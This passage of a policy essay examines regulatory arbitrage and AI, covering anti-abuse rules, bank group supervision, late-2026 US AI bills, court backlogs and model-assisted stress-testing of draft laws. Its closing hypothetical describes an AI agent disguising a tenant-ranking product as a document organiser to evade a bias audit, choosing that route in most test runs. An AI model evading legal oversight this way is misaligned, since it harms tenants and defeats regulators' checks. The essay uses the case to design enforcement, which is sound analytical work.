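**A purpose-based catch-all rule** would let an authority disregard any arrangement that keeps to the wording of a duty but defeats its purpose. It can catch arrangements that nobody predicted, but it leaves honest companies less certain of where they stand. Suppose 100 companies claim an exemption, ten of them abusively, and the authority judges 90% of each group correctly. It will catch nine abusers and wrongly accuse nine honest companies. Others will pay for audits they aren't required to do, or drop a product, to avoid the risk. Advance rulings and an independent panel like the UK's can reduce these problems, but both take time and staff.

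**Applying the same rule to the same activity** makes relabelling pointless. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, adopted this principle for crypto-assets in 2023. If the UK regulated harmful chatbot answers this way, removing the sharing button from a chatbot would no longer change its duties. But the same activity can carry different risks. A bad mortgage, for example, endangers depositors only if the lender takes deposits, as a bank does. Lawmakers also have to define the activity, and any definition sets a new boundary on what the rule covers.

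**One supervisor for the whole group** became an international standard after the collapse of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its two main banks were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its managers ran much of the business from London. No supervisor was responsible for the whole group, and until 1987 different firms audited the two banks. Regulators in several countries shut BCCI down in July 1991 after its auditors reported massive fraud. International bank supervisors had already endorsed supervising groups as a whole, but in 1992 they required, as a minimum standard, that a capable home authority do this for every international bank. In 1995 the EU told its authorities to refuse a bank a licence if its group structure would prevent effective supervision.

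AIG shows a weakness of this remedy, because its group supervisor, the OTS, was unable to oversee it adequately. Group supervision also covers only companies under common ownership, while AI services often depend on contracts between separate companies. For example, a supervisor of the company that sells a credit agent would not supervise the separate company that built the agent's model.

**Shared jurisdiction** lets two authorities act on the same conduct. SIEPR's *Fixing the Fracture*, a 2025 policy brief by the Stanford economist Amit Seru, sets out the arguments from American banking. Supporters say that two supervisors bring different perspectives and can divide the work. Strict federal examiners may also help state examiners gather information, in a "good cop/bad cop" arrangement. Seru thinks shared jurisdiction has serious drawbacks, including inconsistent enforcement, arbitrage and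 delay. He would give regulators performance scorecards and remove duplicate examinations. Merging the regulators is politically hard. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision after the financial crisis but strongly resisted further consolidation.

**A single national rule** that displaces state laws would spare companies several sets of duties and stop them from gaining by moving between states. It can also replace a strict rule with a weak one. In 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, freed national banks from many state laws against predatory lending. Congress narrowed the regulator's power to do so in 2010, after the mortgage crisis. The effect depends largely on whether the national rule is a minimum, which states may exceed, or a maximum.

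### The bills in Congress

The late 2026 proposals in the US Congress differ on this point. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws, so the states would remain as a backup.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
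- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval at release does not by itself cover models that a company uses only internally.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see those internal models. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could help victims when an agent chose the route.

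Anthropic had circulated a different bill, which would override some state laws. The bill would require the government to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking a model. After Politico published the text in October, the company said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

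Start dates matter too. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to begin, which is less of a problem while state laws stay in force. But a national law that displaced state laws immediately and took as long to introduce its own duties would open an 18-month gap.

### In defence of choice and overlap

Avoiding a rule does not always harm the public. When companies leave because a rule is badly drafted, lawmakers can see the harm it does, and they can see a better rule working elsewhere. SIEPR also reports the argument that letting banks choose their regulator limits political interference. EU law protects some choices of this kind. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple avoided Denmark's minimum capital rule by registering a company in the UK, where it did no business. The Court of Justice held that choosing the country with the least restrictive company law is not in itself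 abuse. An examiner therefore needs more than a company's preference for Ireland to show abuse.

Competition between regulators works best when the people who choose the regulator also bear the consequences. A bank's owners gain from a lenient examiner, but depositors and the deposit insurer share the losses if the bank fails. Agarwal and colleagues found a link between lenient examiners and bank failures. The link doesn't prove that leniency caused the failures, but it gives little support to the idea that banks' choice of regulator corrects bad supervision.

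The argument for overlap as a backup is stronger, if the second authority can act independently. The FDIC had a stake in Washington Mutual because it insured the bank's deposits, but the OTS was the main supervisor. A Senate investigation found that the OTS had obstructed the FDIC's oversight of the bank, which collapsed in 2008. A useful backup to an AI regulator would need its own right to demand documents and its own deadline for acting if the first authority does nothing.

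### Can courts keep up?

Ringe and Folkerts accept that courts handle most legal exploits through interpretation. Yew and colleagues cite an example from US patent law, in which several defendants claimed an exemption for experiments while pursuing revenue, and lost. A single ruling can also settle many disputes, so a court may need to reject a trick only once even if a thousand companies copy it.

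AI could overwhelm this system by greatly increasing the number of exploits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's courts can settle 50 new types of exploit a year and companies find 40. If AI raises the number found to 400, the backlog grows by 350 a year, and after three years more than 1,000 types are waiting. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it "naïve" to assume that the legal order will adapt itself to superintelligence. Nobody has measured how many usable exploits AI will find, but courts are slow. Emsland-Stärke shipped its starch in 1987, and the Court of Justice did not rule until December 2000.

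A late ruling can still make an exporter repay a refund, but it cannot undo an eviction or a loan that ruined a debtor. Interpretation by courts is therefore a reasonable defence against abuse when the harm is mostly money that a court can recover. When the harm is irreversible, authorities need the power to suspend an exemption while the court considers the case.

### Checking draft laws with models

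Some drafting mistakes are also hard to fix through interpretation. In July 2026 the German government amended its regulation on occupational diseases to make an expert council's advisory papers confidential. The amendment has the citation defect that Ringe and Folkerts were looking for. By their reading, the power to make it comes from subsection 1a of the statute, but the text cites only subsection 1. A court may have to treat the rule as void even if its purpose is clear.

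A language model could have flagged the mismatch before the government issued the amendment. Ringe and Folkerts suggest that lawmakers use advanced AI to harden legislation, and the TUM Legal Tech Group in Munich is already working on AI-supported drafting for German tax law. Gaps between regimes need a broader check, which might work like this:

1. The drafters give a model the bill, the neighbouring laws and a goal that a company might have, such as launching a product cheaply.
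2. The model proposes many plans, some of them without any mention of loopholes in its instructions.
3. Lawyers discard the plans that would fail and group the rest by how they work.
4. The drafters change the bill and run the search again, including on the laws next to it.

The last step matters because patches often change the wording but leave the exploited mechanism in place, as happened in the SocioHack experiments. US chip controls show the same pattern. The 2022 rules on exports to China included a limit on how fast a chip could exchange data with others, so Nvidia designed versions with slower connections. In 2023 the government replaced that measure with limits on processing performance, but companies could still design chips to fall just under them, as Nvidia did with the H20. The government then required a licence for the H20 in 2025.

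Drafters have one advantage over companies, since they can change the text before it takes effect. But companies can search for gaps later with newer models, and they need only one route that works. The authority should therefore check the text before enactment and repeat the check as models improve. Because the results are a list of working exploits, the authority should keep them confidential until it has closed the gaps.

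### A worked decision

A hypothetical law requires an eight-week bias audit of software that "scores" people who apply to rent a home. Its stated purpose is to find discrimination before landlords use the software. The law exempts software that only organises documents. A company tells its AI agent to launch a scoring product within five weeks. The agent hides the scores, lists the applications from best to worst and registers the product as a document organiser. A manager approves the filing without reading it. By the time a tenants' group complains, the software has ranked 40,000 people.

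*Did the substance change?* No, only the form changed. The examiner runs 1,000 old applications through both versions and gets the same order. Landlords choose one of the first ten applicants in 94% of lettings, so the ranking influences their choice even without visible scores.

*Was there another reason?* The company says that landlords find a list easier to read. But it still displays scores in a neighbouring country that has no audit rule, and it has no research to support its claim. The examiner gives this reason little weight.

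The harm was left partly ungoverned. Equality law still forbids discrimination, and a rejected tenant can sue. But the audit was the only check before use, and few tenants will know they have a case because they never see the ranking.

The agent chose the route. It wrote in its log that the exemption "avoids the eight-week wait", and the examiner finds no sign that a manager knew. The examiner then runs the original agent 100 times under the real law and 100 times under a version in which document organisers need the same audit. The agent uses the exemption in 83 of the first 100 runs and 6 of the second 100, so avoiding the audit explains most of its choices. The managers did not plan the route, but they set a deadline that left no time for the audit and approved a filing they had not read.

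The examiner finds abuse, cancels the exemption and suspends the ranking until the product passes an audit. The company is responsible for what its agent filed. The evidence is too weak to justify a penalty for deliberate avoidance, but a penalty for careless supervision would be fair if the law provides for one. An email showing that a manager had asked for a way around the audit would justify the heavier penalty. If the company had used lists in both countries from the start, its explanation would be believable, and the finding of abuse would be much weaker.

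The regulator decides separately how to close the gap. A new rule could cover any software that uses applicants' characteristics to influence which of them a landlord considers. This would include lists and coloured groups but not software that sorts applications by date. It would work better than a rule that only counts hidden scores as scores, which an agent could avoid by sorting applicants into coloured groups. Before proposing the new wording, the regulator runs the agent under it another 100 times and reads every plan that still avoids the audit.
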